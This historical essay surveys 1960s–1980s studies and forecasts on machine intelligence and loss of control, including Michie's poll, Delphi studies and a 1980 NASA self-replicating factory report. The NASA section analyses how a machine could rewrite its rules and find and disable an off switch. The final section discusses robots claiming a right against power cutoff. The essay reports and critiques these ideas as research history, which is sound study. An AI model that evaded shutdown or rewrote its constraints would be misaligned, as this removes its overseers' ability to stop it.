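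But the same change undermines McCarthy's reason for waiting. He expected people to understand intelligence before they could produce it, so they would know how to control the machines by the time they built them. That would follow if researchers built AI by his preferred route, but not if they trained a system without understanding how it reaches its answers. Neural networks are usually built in this second way, which is close to the alternative he called potentially dangerous.

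His argument about the next computer implies that waiting is even riskier. If a new generation of computers arrives every five years, people who wait until a machine reaches human level to think about policy will have about five years before machines are far beyond them. They would need to agree on rules and build safeguards in that time, and they might spend some of it arguing about whether the machine had really reached human level.

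Governments could have begun to act on some of the group's proposals in 1972. They already had large databases and programs that few people understood, so they could have started to audit the programs and control access to the data. The two-year study might have achieved nothing, but it would have been cheap. American agencies were spending about $6 million a year on AI research, according to the *Science* article in the SIGART Newsletter, and Michie's £4,000 was worth about $10,000, less than a fifth of one per cent of that.

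A group that reasonably decides to wait also needs a way to tell when to stop waiting. The only criterion in the signed conclusion was the phrase "any significant degree". The group could have agreed to meet again in five years, or after a program had passed an agreed test. The participants could fairly have said in 1972 that it was too early for laws or detailed engineering, but they had no good argument against a small continuing study.

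### The poll in *Nature*

Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, which allowed him to check whether five days of discussion had changed their minds. Powell describes the questions but not the answers. She adds that Michie later used the same survey with a larger group. Michie reported in *Nature* the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence.

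The poll asked when a computer would show intelligence at an adult human level. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says the answers were divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question and gives the median as 50 years, or 2022. Almost three-quarters of respondents chose 50 years or more.

These answers were more cautious than the usual picture of early researchers, who are said to have always promised success within twenty years. Grace notes that most later surveys produced medians of only 30 to 40 years. She says that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but that the evidence for this consists of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic anyway. However, respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, with nothing between 20 and 50 years. Somebody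 who expected human-level machines in 35 years had to round up or down, so the true median could have been well below 50.

About half of those who replied rated the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines as "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Expecting this benefit is compatible with seeing a serious risk, because a technology that would be very good for people if it went well could still go badly.

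The takeover result has several weaknesses:

- Michie did not explain how the poll chose its 67 experts, or how many others declined to take part.
- He did not say how many of the 67 answered the question about takeover.
- He did not define "takeover". It could have meant a violent revolt, or people's gradual dependence on machines they could no longer overrule.
- He reported no answer between "negligible" and "substantial", so it is unclear where someone who put the risk at 3 per cent would have gone.
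- "Ultimate" sets no date. A respondent could have called the risk substantial and expected it in a thousand years.

The missing answers could change the result a lot. Suppose 50 of the 67 experts replied and 25 of those 50 chose "substantial" or "overwhelming". The share of worried experts among all 67 would be 37 per cent if the other 17 all thought the risk negligible, and 63 per cent if they were all worried.

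Even the lower figure would suggest that serious concern about the danger was not limited to a few eccentrics. The poll is direct evidence that a substantial minority of specialists, and perhaps a majority, would not call the risk negligible when asked. It is much weaker evidence that they had thought about it, since a respondent could tick a box in a few seconds. McCarthy, who had clearly thought about it for longer, believed that nothing needed to be done yet.

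### The Delphi study of AI products

The subject received more attention the following summer. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) reports three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI at the field's main international conference, held at Stanford in August 1973. The organisers also planned a public discussion of how much of human intelligence computers could and should match or exceed, with Weizenbaum among the speakers.

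At the same conference, two researchers from the aerospace company Lockheed and two from the Stanford Research Institute presented a Delphi study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). They began from the view that machines were still far from human intelligence. They asked experts when particular AI products would exist as prototypes and go on sale, and how possible and desirable each product's applications and effects would be.

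The four researchers described their method in IEEE Spectrum (1974), a magazine for electrical engineers. They drew up a list of 21 products and tried it out at a workshop, where participants imagined that they were advising a company on what to sell. Separately, 41 AI experts answered questionnaires in three rounds, which took each of them about five hours in all. The magazine article gives these dates for prototypes:

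| Product | Expected prototype | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System that identifies people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Governments might monitor individuals |
| Automatic medical diagnostician | About 1980 | Doctors might need different training |
| Factory robot that can see what it handles | About 1980 | Production workers might lose their jobs |
| System that gathers facts and draws conclusions from them | Early 1980s | Governments might monitor citizens' actions |
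| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Secretaries might lose their jobs |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | It might be hard to say when a person had died |

Some of these dates were much too early. Dictation as accurate as a human typist's took decades longer, and artificial livers and lungs still cannot permanently replace real ones. The experts predicted the effects more accurately, since governments do use face recognition to monitor people. Workshop participants also thought it feasible to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a machine, an idea Weizenbaum later called obscene.

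The article does not print the desirability ratings, but it does describe the method's faults. Some experts disliked the approach and answered half-heartedly. The researchers also asked people to rate their own expertise, so that those who knew most could be given more weight. But true experts tended to be modest and novices to exaggerate, so nearly everyone came out as moderately expert.

The editors introduced the article by saying that automatic thinkers "may 'control' our future", but the study's questions, as the article describes them, were not about machines taking control. The researchers did worry that people might come to depend completely on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting, and that fewer people would make the important decisions. By "machine takeover" they meant machines taking over human tasks. Because the panel considered a typewriter, a diagnostician and a factory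 robot separately, it had no reason to ask what a machine that combined them might do. This design made it almost inevitable that the study would leave out takeover in Good's sense, which requires one machine with many abilities.

The researchers were more specific about physical safety than the Serbelloni group had been. Some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure people, and the researchers asked whether designers should be free to release them into streets and homes without review. They also asked who should decide whether a machine's rules for making judgements were antisocial, and who should check them.

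They proposed a review board like those for safety and ethics in medicine. AI researchers would sit on it, with lawyers and political advisers as needed. It could recommend legislation, set standards and suggest guidelines for robots that work among people. Such a board could have refused to approve a dangerous household robot, but Michie's city would have been harder for it to deal with, because every system in the network might pass its own review before engineers connected them.

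## What government bodies, international institutes and companies said

Donald Michie never managed to reconvene the group that had met on Lake Como. But in the summer of 1980, a small team working for NASA, the American space agency, took up one of the group's fears, that people might build a machine they could not switch off. NASA had ordered the study to find out whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself, but the team thought it prudent to ask also how anyone would control one. Other official studies of AI mostly dealt with costs, jobs, weapons and foreign competition.

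### Carl Sagan's study group

By the late 1970s NASA's spacecraft were collecting more data than scientists could easily sort through, and the cost of running missions from the ground was rising. In 1977 Stanley Sadin, an official at NASA's headquarters, requested a study of how AI and robotics could help. The astronomer Carl Sagan chaired the study group, whose members included Marvin Minsky. *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980) is the group's final report.

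The group had to find uses for the technology, estimate the benefits and recommend research. It cited an estimate that NASA could save $1.5 billion a year by 2000, but added that the true figure might be several times larger or smaller. One of its examples was a vehicle exploring Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach the planet, so a vehicle that moved a little and then waited for new orders would work only 4 per cent of the time. A vehicle that made more decisions itself should work at least 80 per cent of the time.

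The group therefore recommended that people give up some control. It expected spacecraft to take over more and more of the elementary decisions while people kept the high-level ones. Later explorers might contact Earth only when called or when something needed immediate attention.

The section on social impact covers alienation at work, unemployment, and resources and the environment, but not control of the machines. Its conclusions come from a 1977 book by Herbert Simon, who found little evidence that automation had made jobs less satisfying, argued that full employment was possible at any level of technology, and thought computers would make people more aware of the distant effects of their actions. The omission of control is understandable, because a vehicle on Mars that didn't follow instructions could waste money but would not hurt anyone. Minsky, at least, could have raised the matter,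 since only four years later he warned about programs that make themselves more powerful.

The group concluded that NASA was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science and had used computers unimaginatively, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). NASA's advisory council then held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, later called the workshop's origins "something of a 'put up job'", because he and the council's chairman had arranged it to encourage wilder thinking.

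### A factory that copies itself

One working group at Woods Hole considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from local materials, starting with 100 tons of machinery. A factory that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, at about 167 tons a year, but one that could also build more factories would need less than 20 years. As an illustration, if the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 8,192 after 13 years, and together they could make well over a million tons of cells a year.

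Frosch was enthusiastic. In a speech that September he said the technology was already available and engineers could develop such a machine in a decade or so, which was far too optimistic. In 1980 NASA spent less than $1 million on a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara, involving 65 scientists, engineers and agency staff. The study's leaders had informally decided to avoid machines that fully copy themselves, because the subject was controversial. In the third week Frosch insisted that somebody look at them, and four participants broke away to form their own team. One of the four was Robert Freitas, co-author of the 2004 history, so this account of the split may favour his team.

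Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team's chapter is more than 60 pages long and mostly about engineering, but about six pages discuss what the machines might mean for human survival and evolution. The team wrote that an artificial intelligence might become an adversary whether or not it could reproduce, and that a reproducing machine might become a threat whether or not it was intelligent. It considered these practical questions because it expected both kinds of machine within several decades.

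### Rules that a machine could get around

The team started with the problem of wrong instructions, which Norbert Wiener had described twenty years earlier. Its example was a literal-minded idiot driving a bulldozer. If someone tells him to drive into the car park, he does so even when it is full of cars. The team argued that people therefore need machines that do what is good for them even when they have forgotten to spell it out, but admitted that people may not always know how to define "good".

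It said Isaac Asimov's Three Laws were an excellent account of what people need but no help in achieving it. It argued that the laws would work only if a robot did not injure people and had common sense, intelligence and consciousness. The team feared that consciousness might arise by itself as computers became more complex, and that the result could be catastrophic if it came before the other three properties. The team therefore said researchers should secure those three first.

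Researchers can try to build common sense and intelligence, but the first property on the list is the good behaviour that the whole list was meant to secure, so the advice assumes much of what it is supposed to provide. The team also didn't explain why consciousness would make a machine dangerous, when a factory that kept producing spare parts could destroy a town without being conscious.

The next argument is much better. A machine that can reproduce in surroundings nobody has prepared for it must be able to change some of its own programming, so it might "program around" any rules its makers had given it. The team considered three ways to prevent this and found weaknesses in each:

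- Engineers could build the rules into permanent circuits, but clever software can get around circuits in a large system, and a machine that repairs itself can probably also rewire itself.
- They could spread the rules through the whole machine, in the hope that it could never understand so much of itself at once, but this might not work either.
- They could leave the rules out of the machine's description of itself, but Richard Laing, a member of the team, had shown that a machine can in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body, without any description.

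The team concluded that guaranteeing the good behaviour of an intelligent machine of this kind was nearly impossible, as it is with people. It suggested teaching machines right and wrong and the reasons for moral rules, and expected, without giving evidence, that they would follow these teachings more faithfully than people do. But a machine that can rewrite its rules can presumably also rewrite what it has learned.

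These arguments show that a machine could remove its rules, but not that it would want to. A repair robot that can disconnect its own safety circuit has no reason to do so unless the circuit interferes with one of its goals. Arthur Samuel had made a similar point against Wiener, denying that machines have a will of their own.

### Pulling the plug

The team then addressed people who take comfort in thinking they can always pull the plug. It first replied that people come to depend on their machines and institutions. It asked whether Americans could "unplug" all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays their pensions. Joseph Weizenbaum had made the same argument about banks and armies, and it applies even to machines with no intelligence.

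The team's other reply was that a sufficiently intelligent machine might learn to prevent people from switching it off. The team first asked whether engineers could build an off switch that the machine could never get around. It then turned to a question that seemed easier to study: what is the simplest machine that could find and disable a hidden off switch? It reached no firm conclusion but thought such a machine would need at least four capabilities. The table adds an explanation of how each would help the machine and why a factory left alone on the Moon might need it anyway.

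| Capability | Use in avoiding shutdown | Use in running the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Forming new concepts | Working out that an off switch exists and what it does | Dealing with problems that nobody foresaw |
| Inspecting itself | Finding the switch | Finding worn or broken parts |
| Writing its own programs | Getting around a switch in the software | Adapting to different ground or materials |
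| Rebuilding itself | Removing a switch in the hardware | Making repairs |

This is one of the most useful passages about loss of control from before 2000, because it gives engineers something to check. If a machine needs all four capabilities to stop people from switching it off, people can keep that power by leaving one out. But the right-hand column shows how expensive that would be. The factory was meant to save the cost of sending people to the Moon, and if it could not inspect or rebuild itself, it would need a repair crew.

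The list also covers only the technical ways of avoiding shutdown. In I. J. Good's 1970 story, the machine stays on by advising its owners on who should guard the switch, so it never has to find or rebuild anything. The team called it urgent to find out whether the four capabilities were sufficient. Asking whether they were necessary would have been just as useful, since the team had itself shown that people may be unable to pull a working plug.

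### Machines that evolve

The team explained how the missing motive could arise through evolution. Reproducing machines would pass on their programs as animals pass on genes, and the programs would sometimes change. If one machine began to concentrate on copying itself and neglect its other work, its descendants would do the same and might soon outnumber the rest.

Suppose, for example, that 999 out of 1,000 machines divide their time between work and copying, and double in number every two years. The other machine copies itself all the time, and its descendants double every year. After 20 years there are about 1.02 million normal machines and 1.05 million of the constant copiers. Ten years later the copiers outnumber the normal machines by more than 30 to 1. Nobody gave them the goal of spreading, and they don't need to understand what they are doing.

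The team went on to argue that machines that helped their relatives and dismantled unrelated machines would leave more copies of themselves than machines that helped everybody. Unrelated machines would then benefit from imitating the signals of relatives to get repairs and energy, and the others would benefit from getting better at detecting the fraud. Deception could therefore arise without any programmer intending it. If machines became this socially sophisticated, the team suggested, people might have no right to command them and should perhaps "quietly emancipate them".

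Samuel's argument about will does not refute this one, because selection can produce harmful behaviour that was not in the original instructions. Engineers can copy programs far more accurately than animals copy genes, which is a better objection. A factory could compare every new program with the original and start only the machines whose programs matched. But the team wanted later generations to differ from their parents when they moved to different surroundings, and it expected the programs to grow longer. Engineers who allow useful changes need a way to recognise harmful ones, which is much harder than checking that two copies match.

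The team also proposed ways to limit the number of machines. A counter in each program could stop reproduction after a set number of copies, or people on Earth could send a signal to cut off a factory's power. The team thought cutting the power would be fairly easy because a factory would have a central power supply, whereas an animal produces energy in every cell. This argument is reasonable for a simple factory but weak for the intelligent machines the team had just described, because they could rewire themselves.

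Smaller machines, weighing about 100 kilograms to 10 tonnes, would be harder to control once there were many of them. One idea was to build predator machines to take them apart. The team claimed that a steadily growing supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided that destroying a machine was much faster than building one. This is true only if the predators start early enough. Suppose the machines would double every month if left alone, and ten predators can each destroy 100 a month. A population of 800 would gain 800 machines in the first month and lose 1,000, so it would soon die out. A population of 5,000 would gain 5,000 and lose 1,000, and after a few months no steady supply of predators could catch up.

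The team saw four long-term possibilities: people might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, the two might live separately, or they might form a partnership. It found the partnership the most exciting. It quoted a 1974 prediction that machines would make carbon-based life extinct, but called such views unduly pessimistic without explaining why.

A separate section on ethics consists largely of questions. The team asked whether intelligent robots would be slaves, and whether they should have better rights than humans if they became more sensitive. It asked how a lunar factory could detect false signals, hostile software or foreign machines that entered it. It also wondered whether robot armies would make war too horrible to contemplate, move it into space, or lead to more small wars because the machines would be cheap and few people would get hurt. The last suggestion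 is serious, since a government that risks no soldiers has one less reason to avoid a fight, but the team did not develop it.

### What became of the plan

The NASA report dealt directly with loss of control, and the team gave reasons that a critic can examine. It was not an official study of the danger, however, because the agency had asked for something else and four people added the warning on their own initiative. It also differs from Vernor Vinge's talk at a 1993 NASA symposium, where the agency published one speaker's opinion.

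The team wanted NASA to begin with a laboratory demonstration in which a computer with mechanical arms would assemble a second computer and another set of arms from ready-made parts. In later stages, the arms would work with smaller and smaller parts and finally build the machines that made the parts. Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle, the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. One team member applied to NASA for a further study, without result. Charles Rosen, a robotics expert who admired the work, failed to interest the National Science Foundation in it. In June 1983, Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the idea.

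The questions about control were dropped along with the plan for the factory. This was reasonable for a reproducing factory, since nobody was building one. But the team had written that an intelligent machine might become an adversary even if it never reproduced, and governments were about to spend far more on AI than ever before.

### The meeting at Laxenburg

By 1983 Japan had its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer, and Britain, West Germany and the United States had started large programmes of their own. Robert Trappl, an AI researcher at the University of Vienna, was increasingly worried about where the work might lead. He persuaded the Austrian science ministry to pay for a study. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis at Laxenburg, near Vienna, which had members on both sides of the Cold War, helped him organise a three-day meeting in August.

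Trappl (1986) wrote in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* that the study aimed to assess the effects of AI "in order to avoid potential damage" and to encourage useful research. That makes it closer to an official inquiry into danger than either of the NASA studies. He invited twelve researchers from the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and six other European countries. He asked each what they expected over the next ten years in research, other sciences, society and the economy, and invited them to speculate about the longer term. Trappl admitted that inviting only AI researchers might lead to omissions. A later conference was to include sociologists, political scientists and decision makers.

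Trappl's overview lists eight main effects. Four are about work, new industries, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the influence of computing on other sciences. The other four are better surveillance, more vulnerable weapons, computers and robots with "individuality", and drastic changes in how people understand themselves. The list does not include loss of control to machines.

The contributors disagreed most about jobs. Makoto Nagao of Japan expected intelligent systems to create more jobs than they destroyed. Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, expected factory and office work to shrink drastically and was unsure whether enough new jobs would replace it. Trappl cited a forecast by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin that rapid change could eliminate 20 million American jobs by 2000, or 11 per cent of the total. American unemployment in 2000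 was about 4 per cent. This fits the 1966 automation commission's finding that people can usually find other work when demand is strong, though some jobs may still have disappeared.

### Weapons, surveillance and machine politicians

In the military part of his overview, Trappl described DARPA's plans for autonomous vehicles and battle management, and identified two dangers. First, an enemy who knew an expert system's rules and had a faster computer could predict its actions more easily than a human commander's. Second, programmers could not find every error in such a complicated program, and in battle there would be too little time to correct an obviously wrong action. Trappl quoted the computer scientist Charles Hoare, who had pleaded in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that nobody use the Pentagon's new programming language, Ada, in its existing state for nuclear power stations, cruise missiles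 or early-warning systems.

Both dangers are weaknesses of the weapon, and reducing one can make the other worse. A commander could make an expert system harder to predict by adding some randomness to its decisions, but this would also make it harder for its programmers to test. Both dangers can arise while people control the weapon, although if it makes a mistake too quickly for anyone to correct, it is in practice out of their control for a few seconds.

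The political part is mainly about surveillance. Computers could analyse the pictures from every camera in streets, banks and stations, trace each person's movements and companions, and listen to telephone calls. Trappl thought this could make powerful people even more powerful. Ivan Havel, a contributor from Czechoslovakia, also mentioned the surveillance of private conversations, but blamed the technology less. He argued that the inventor of the microphone is not fully responsible for hidden microphones, since people wanted to spy on each other long before, and that it is more important to cure the social climate that makes them want to. This overlooks how a computer that understands speech can let police listen to everybody, instead of only the people they have enough human listeners to spy on.

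Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale University came closest to discussing machines in power. They imagined a program a hundred years in the future that devised a politician's strategy, wrote the speeches and analysed the opponent's record. They wrote that a program that knew so much "should be a candidate itself". They did not expect people to vote for computers, but they expected programs to play a growing part in government, for example by preparing a national budget that reflected the leadership's goals. They presented this as a benefit, whereas C. M. Cade had described much the same development in 1966 as a way for governments to lose control of their countries. Schank and Slade did not ask what would happen if ministers could no longer judge whether the program's budget actually served their goals.

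Trappl also suggested three joint projects for American and Soviet researchers. They could write a program to translate between Russian and English, to help avoid misunderstandings on the hot line between the two governments. They could build a shared computer model of the world to show where the two sides' views differed. They could study past crises that had or had not led to war, and put what they learned into an expert system to help leaders in the next crisis.

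He admitted that the last idea was naive, but asked whether it was any wiser to build an expert system for a cruise missile. His own warning about errors would also apply to a program for handling crises, but diplomats would have time to disagree with it, and even a bad program might give the two sides something to discuss. He compared its cost to that of a single missile, and at that price it would have been worth trying.

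### A forecast that Boden called sensational

The idea of machines beyond human control came up in the drafts for the Laxenburg meeting, collected in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983). In her draft, Boden described a recent BBC science programme in which a senior computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that intelligent machines would take over all the really important problems. He argued that people who taught chimpanzees to speak would soon tire of talking to them about bananas, and that superintelligent machines would likewise be bored by people and leave them to play among themselves.

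Boden used this as an example of the sensationalism that she wanted researchers to stop encouraging. One of her two complaints was that such reports present as imminent what would take decades of research, if it was possible at all. This was fair in 1983, when expert systems could explain their conclusions only by repeating the rules they had used. But the complaint is about timing, and it leaves open what people should do if the machines eventually arrive.

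Boden also complained that talk of this kind hides human responsibility. Her example was a British television advertisement in which six makes of computer compared their own prices and performance, and all chose the same one. Viewers were supposed to conclude that they should choose it too, but all six computers were running the same program, which somebody working for the advertiser must have written. Boden thought the trick fairly harmless when it sold computers, but worried about what would happen if people accepted political decisions on the same grounds.

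Boden was right about the advertisement, and her point applies to any machine whose choices follow from criteria that a programmer wrote down. It applies less well to programs that nobody fully understands, which also worried her. She noted that some systems had taken several years of work to build, that their original programmers might be retired or dead, and that even computer scientists found them very difficult to evaluate or change. Her remedy was clear documentation of what each program does. This would help a hospital or a law firm, but it would be no use against the machines in the BBC programme, whose thoughts people supposedly could not understand.

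Loss of control came up only briefly at Laxenburg, and the one contributor who discussed a clear example of it wanted to correct the public's impression. This was probably partly because contributors were asked to describe the next ten years. Researchers given that task will mostly write about products they can already partly build, which in 1983 were expert systems for doctors and engineers. The NASA team had to imagine a machine that would work alone for decades, far from any person, so it could hardly avoid asking who would be in charge.

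### Rivals, customers and Congress

American officials had worried about Soviet intelligent machines twenty years before the Laxenburg meeting. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned the president's brother Robert that the Soviet Union's commitment to cybernetics could give it an enormous economic advantage. He thought that by 1970 computers that taught themselves might be running whole Soviet industries. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency were following the subject, and the president's science adviser set up a panel to examine it.

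Schlesinger feared that the machines would work well for the Soviet Union. The Soviet advantage never appeared, partly because the leadership did not fund the nationwide computer network that its cyberneticists wanted.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology until 1995, treated AI mainly as a matter of work and research policy. Its 1984 report on computerised manufacturing covered employment, education and workplace conditions, much as the automation commission had in 1966. Its 1985 report on research and development in information technology used AI as a case study. Both were staffed official studies for Congress, but neither examined whether people could lose control of machines.

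Companies had commercial reasons to forecast machine intelligence. In the 1990s, British Telecom's futurologists published timelines with expected dates for new technologies, including advances in machine intelligence. Such dates could help managers plan products, but not judge whether those products would be safe.

IBM had the opposite interest around 1960, when it was trying to sell computers to people who found them alarming. By the usual account in histories of AI, publicity for Samuel's checkers program and for a program that proved geometry theorems worried customers and shareholders. IBM's salesmen answered that a computer does only what people tell it to do, a saying that Good complained of hearing at conferences. Samuel worked for IBM when he wrote that AI was no threat to man, so his statement suited his employer, but he still thought so in 1981, long after leaving the company.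 IBM had also received the opposite view privately, in a 1959 research report where Good first wrote that an explosion of machine intelligence might exterminate the human race.

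## Whether scenario planning and wargames covered machine intelligence

In 1980 four members of a NASA study team asked what a machine would need in order to stop people from switching it off. They wrote down arguments and questions, but they did not develop alternative scenarios or run a wargame between the machine and a crew trying to regain control. Research institutes and armed forces had been using both methods for decades. If contingency planners ever considered this danger, their scenarios and wargames are the best place to look for evidence of it.

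### RAND's forecast of 1964

RAND, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used it to forecast developments up to fifty years ahead in six areas: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants.

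Each area had its own panel, which answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Panellists first suggested developments, then estimated when each would happen. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist thought a development had an even chance of occurring. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. Later rounds also gave panellists some of the dissenters' reasons.

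In its second round, the automation panel considered whether and when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers varied widely, and the upper quartile was "never", meaning that about a quarter of the panel or more did not expect it to happen. Gordon and Helmer thought that unclear wording might explain some of the disagreement. In the third round, they asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. In the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

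The panel agreed more closely, partly because the question had become much narrower. If computers became the most significant intelligence on earth, people would have to ask who was in charge, but a panellist could estimate when a machine would do well in a test without thinking about control. The Delphi method tends to narrow questions in this way because everybody must understand them in the same way. The 1973 Delphi study of AI products had a similar fault, since its questions covered each product separately.

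The panel also agreed unusually closely on the date. Gordon and Helmer found a rough pattern across the study that when the median date was x years away, the quartiles were typically about 2x/3 and 5x/3 years away. For a median of 1990, which was 26 years away, the pattern gives quartiles of about 1981 and 2007, a range of 26 years, but the panel's actual range was 16 years. In 1990, and still at the end of 1999, no machine could do what the panel had described, so its close agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

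Even so, these experts gave dates for something like human-level intelligence eight years before Donald Michie's poll. Their dates were for a high score on a printed test, which probably shouldn't count as human-level intelligence, because a machine could get one and still be unable to run a shop. If it does count, theirs is an earlier survey of the subject than Michie's.

### What Gordon and Helmer warned about

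Gordon and Helmer used the forecasts to describe the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. Their world of 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and robots for menial work. They also gave four warnings of their own, which covered war, the unequal distribution of resources, the social effects of automation, and the misuse of genetic engineering and longer lifespans, but not machines that people could not control.

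Gordon and Helmer's warning about automation came closest. They feared that robots would leave large parts of the population without suitable work, and that only "the very ablest people" would still be needed to manage the economy. But their panel expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by 1990, which would put it ahead of more than 99.9 per cent of people. The panel also expected widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning by 1979. Two years later, C. M. Cade combined these two ideas in an argument that governments would hand their decisions to superior machines. Gordon and Helmer didn't make that connection, and assumed without discussion that people would do the managing.

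The other panels dealt with related subjects. The weapons panel forecast battlefield computers and robot sentries, and Gordon and Helmer suggested that automatic decision-making could help direct combat. The war panel estimated an 11 per cent chance that a major war, if one broke out, would begin inadvertently. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 later showed one way this could happen.

Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one. But they described one world at three dates, based mostly on median answers. A planner could not use these descriptions to compare a future in which people controlled the high-IQ machines with one in which they did not. The study covered machine intelligence among many other subjects, and its conclusions did not mention losing control to machines, although a question that the researchers rewrote arguably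 implied that possibility.

### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist known for his work on nuclear war, published *The Year 2000* in 1967 with Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics). *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the book as one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener also contributed an article to Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which records the discussions of a commission on the future chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. One of the commission's working sessions dealt with alternative futures.

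Kahn and Wiener thought that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of the most human-like intellectual abilities, perhaps including artistic and creative ones. They also wrote that if computers could not do this, finding that out would be one of the century's most important discoveries. Their list of a hundred very likely innovations included computers that would to some degree be intellectual collaborators. They put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of less likely but important possibilities.

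The book's scenarios explore differences in international politics rather than machine intelligence. Kahn and Wiener began with a "standard world", in which existing trends continued without great surprises, and then varied it so that countries cooperated more closely, countries turned inward, or the world became more disorderly. A machine with more creative ability than people would affect every version, along with the forecasts of economic growth and military power on which they rest.

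Kahn and Wiener did not think "true" artificial intelligence very likely, so it was reasonable to leave it out of the standard world. That is a weaker reason for leaving it out of every variation, because a planner has good reason to study an unlikely event that would do enormous harm. They described nuclear wars in some detail for this reason, though they did not expect one. Machine intelligence was an important aside in the book, but no scenario was about it.

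One explanation is the forecasters' backgrounds. In *Futurism*, a survey of the field for the US Office of Naval Research, Oxenfeldt (1973) traced its growth to government money and to people who had started at RAND. He thought this might explain why futurists paid disproportionate attention to international relations and weapons technology. He also wrote that their major purpose was to prevent many of the events they forecast. That purpose gave them good reason to examine a takeover by machines, but few government customers asked for such studies.

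Companies had different customers and asked different questions. *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), a Delphi study that survives among IBM documents, had the stated aims of determining what people would use data processing for in the future and which capabilities they would need. It asked what users intended to do, regardless of technical limits. It could easily have asked what users might want to prevent as well, but this was not among its aims.

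### Robots in the Hawaii courts

The state courts of Hawaii had a small futures research programme in the 1980s. Its staff forecast the number of cases, studied the effects of proposed laws and published a newsletter on emerging issues, meaning those that decision makers hardly knew about but that could have a large impact. Two of its planners, McNally and Inayatullah (1988), argued in *The Rights of Robots* that there was a strong possibility that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, between 2013 and 2038.

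The paper, subtitled *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, was not an official study. McNally and Inayatullah thanked the courts for the time to do the research but said the courts did not necessarily share their views. They reported that government officials often questioned the credibility of an agency that funded such work. In *The Rights of Your Robots* (1998), Inayatullah called the paper the most ridiculed thing he had written. Some of his Pakistani colleagues asked why he worried about robots when people in Pakistan lacked human rights.

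Much of the paper is about respect for robots, animals and nature, but it also discusses harm caused by robots. McNally and Inayatullah described a recent accident in Michigan in which a robot's arm fatally pinned a machinist against a safety pole. Existing law could treat this as an industrial accident. They expected harder cases once robots began to reprogram themselves in response to their surroundings, because a robot might then commit a crime that no programmer had intended. A court would have to decide whether the robot could intend anything, and whether to reprogram it, take it apart, or penalise its owner, designer, manufacturer or programmer.

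They took several possible answers from a 1981 article by Sam Lehman-Wilzig. If the law treats a robot as a product, those who made, sold, installed or repaired it may be liable. If the law treats it as a dangerous animal, the owner's responsibility is much the same, but the court has accepted that the robot has something like awareness. Lehman-Wilzig thought this was the critical step, after which the law would inevitably move towards treating robots as children or as agents acting on another person's orders. "Inevitably" is too strong, since courts have recognised for centuries that a dog can be dangerous without treating it as a child.

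McNally and Inayatullah also noticed that if a robot injured somebody, its manufacturer would have a reason to claim that the robot had reprogrammed itself since the sale, because the company could then argue that it was not liable. This point is sharper than most of the paper's speculation about friendship and marriage with robots. A practical remedy, which they did not propose, would be to hold the company legally responsible for any reprogramming that its design allows, giving it a reason to limit such reprogramming.

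McNally and Inayatullah also imagined machines taking over their own employer's work. Computers would first find precedents for judges, then help settle disputes, and eventually decide most cases, leaving human judges mainly to hear appeals. Power would move from judges to programmers. Later the computers might change their own programs and devise new solutions. McNally and Inayatullah expected mostly benefits, such as faster trials, though Joseph Weizenbaum would have regarded this as a danger. They thought people might trust the machines partly because of "the magic they invoke".

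McNally and Inayatullah wrote that robots might demand, among other rights, protection against having their power supply cut off. I. J. Good and the NASA team had worried that an intelligent machine might get around its off switch by trickery or rewiring. A machine with a legal right to power could ask a court to forbid the shutdown. McNally and Inayatullah did not discuss how this right would affect people who needed to stop a dangerous machine quickly.

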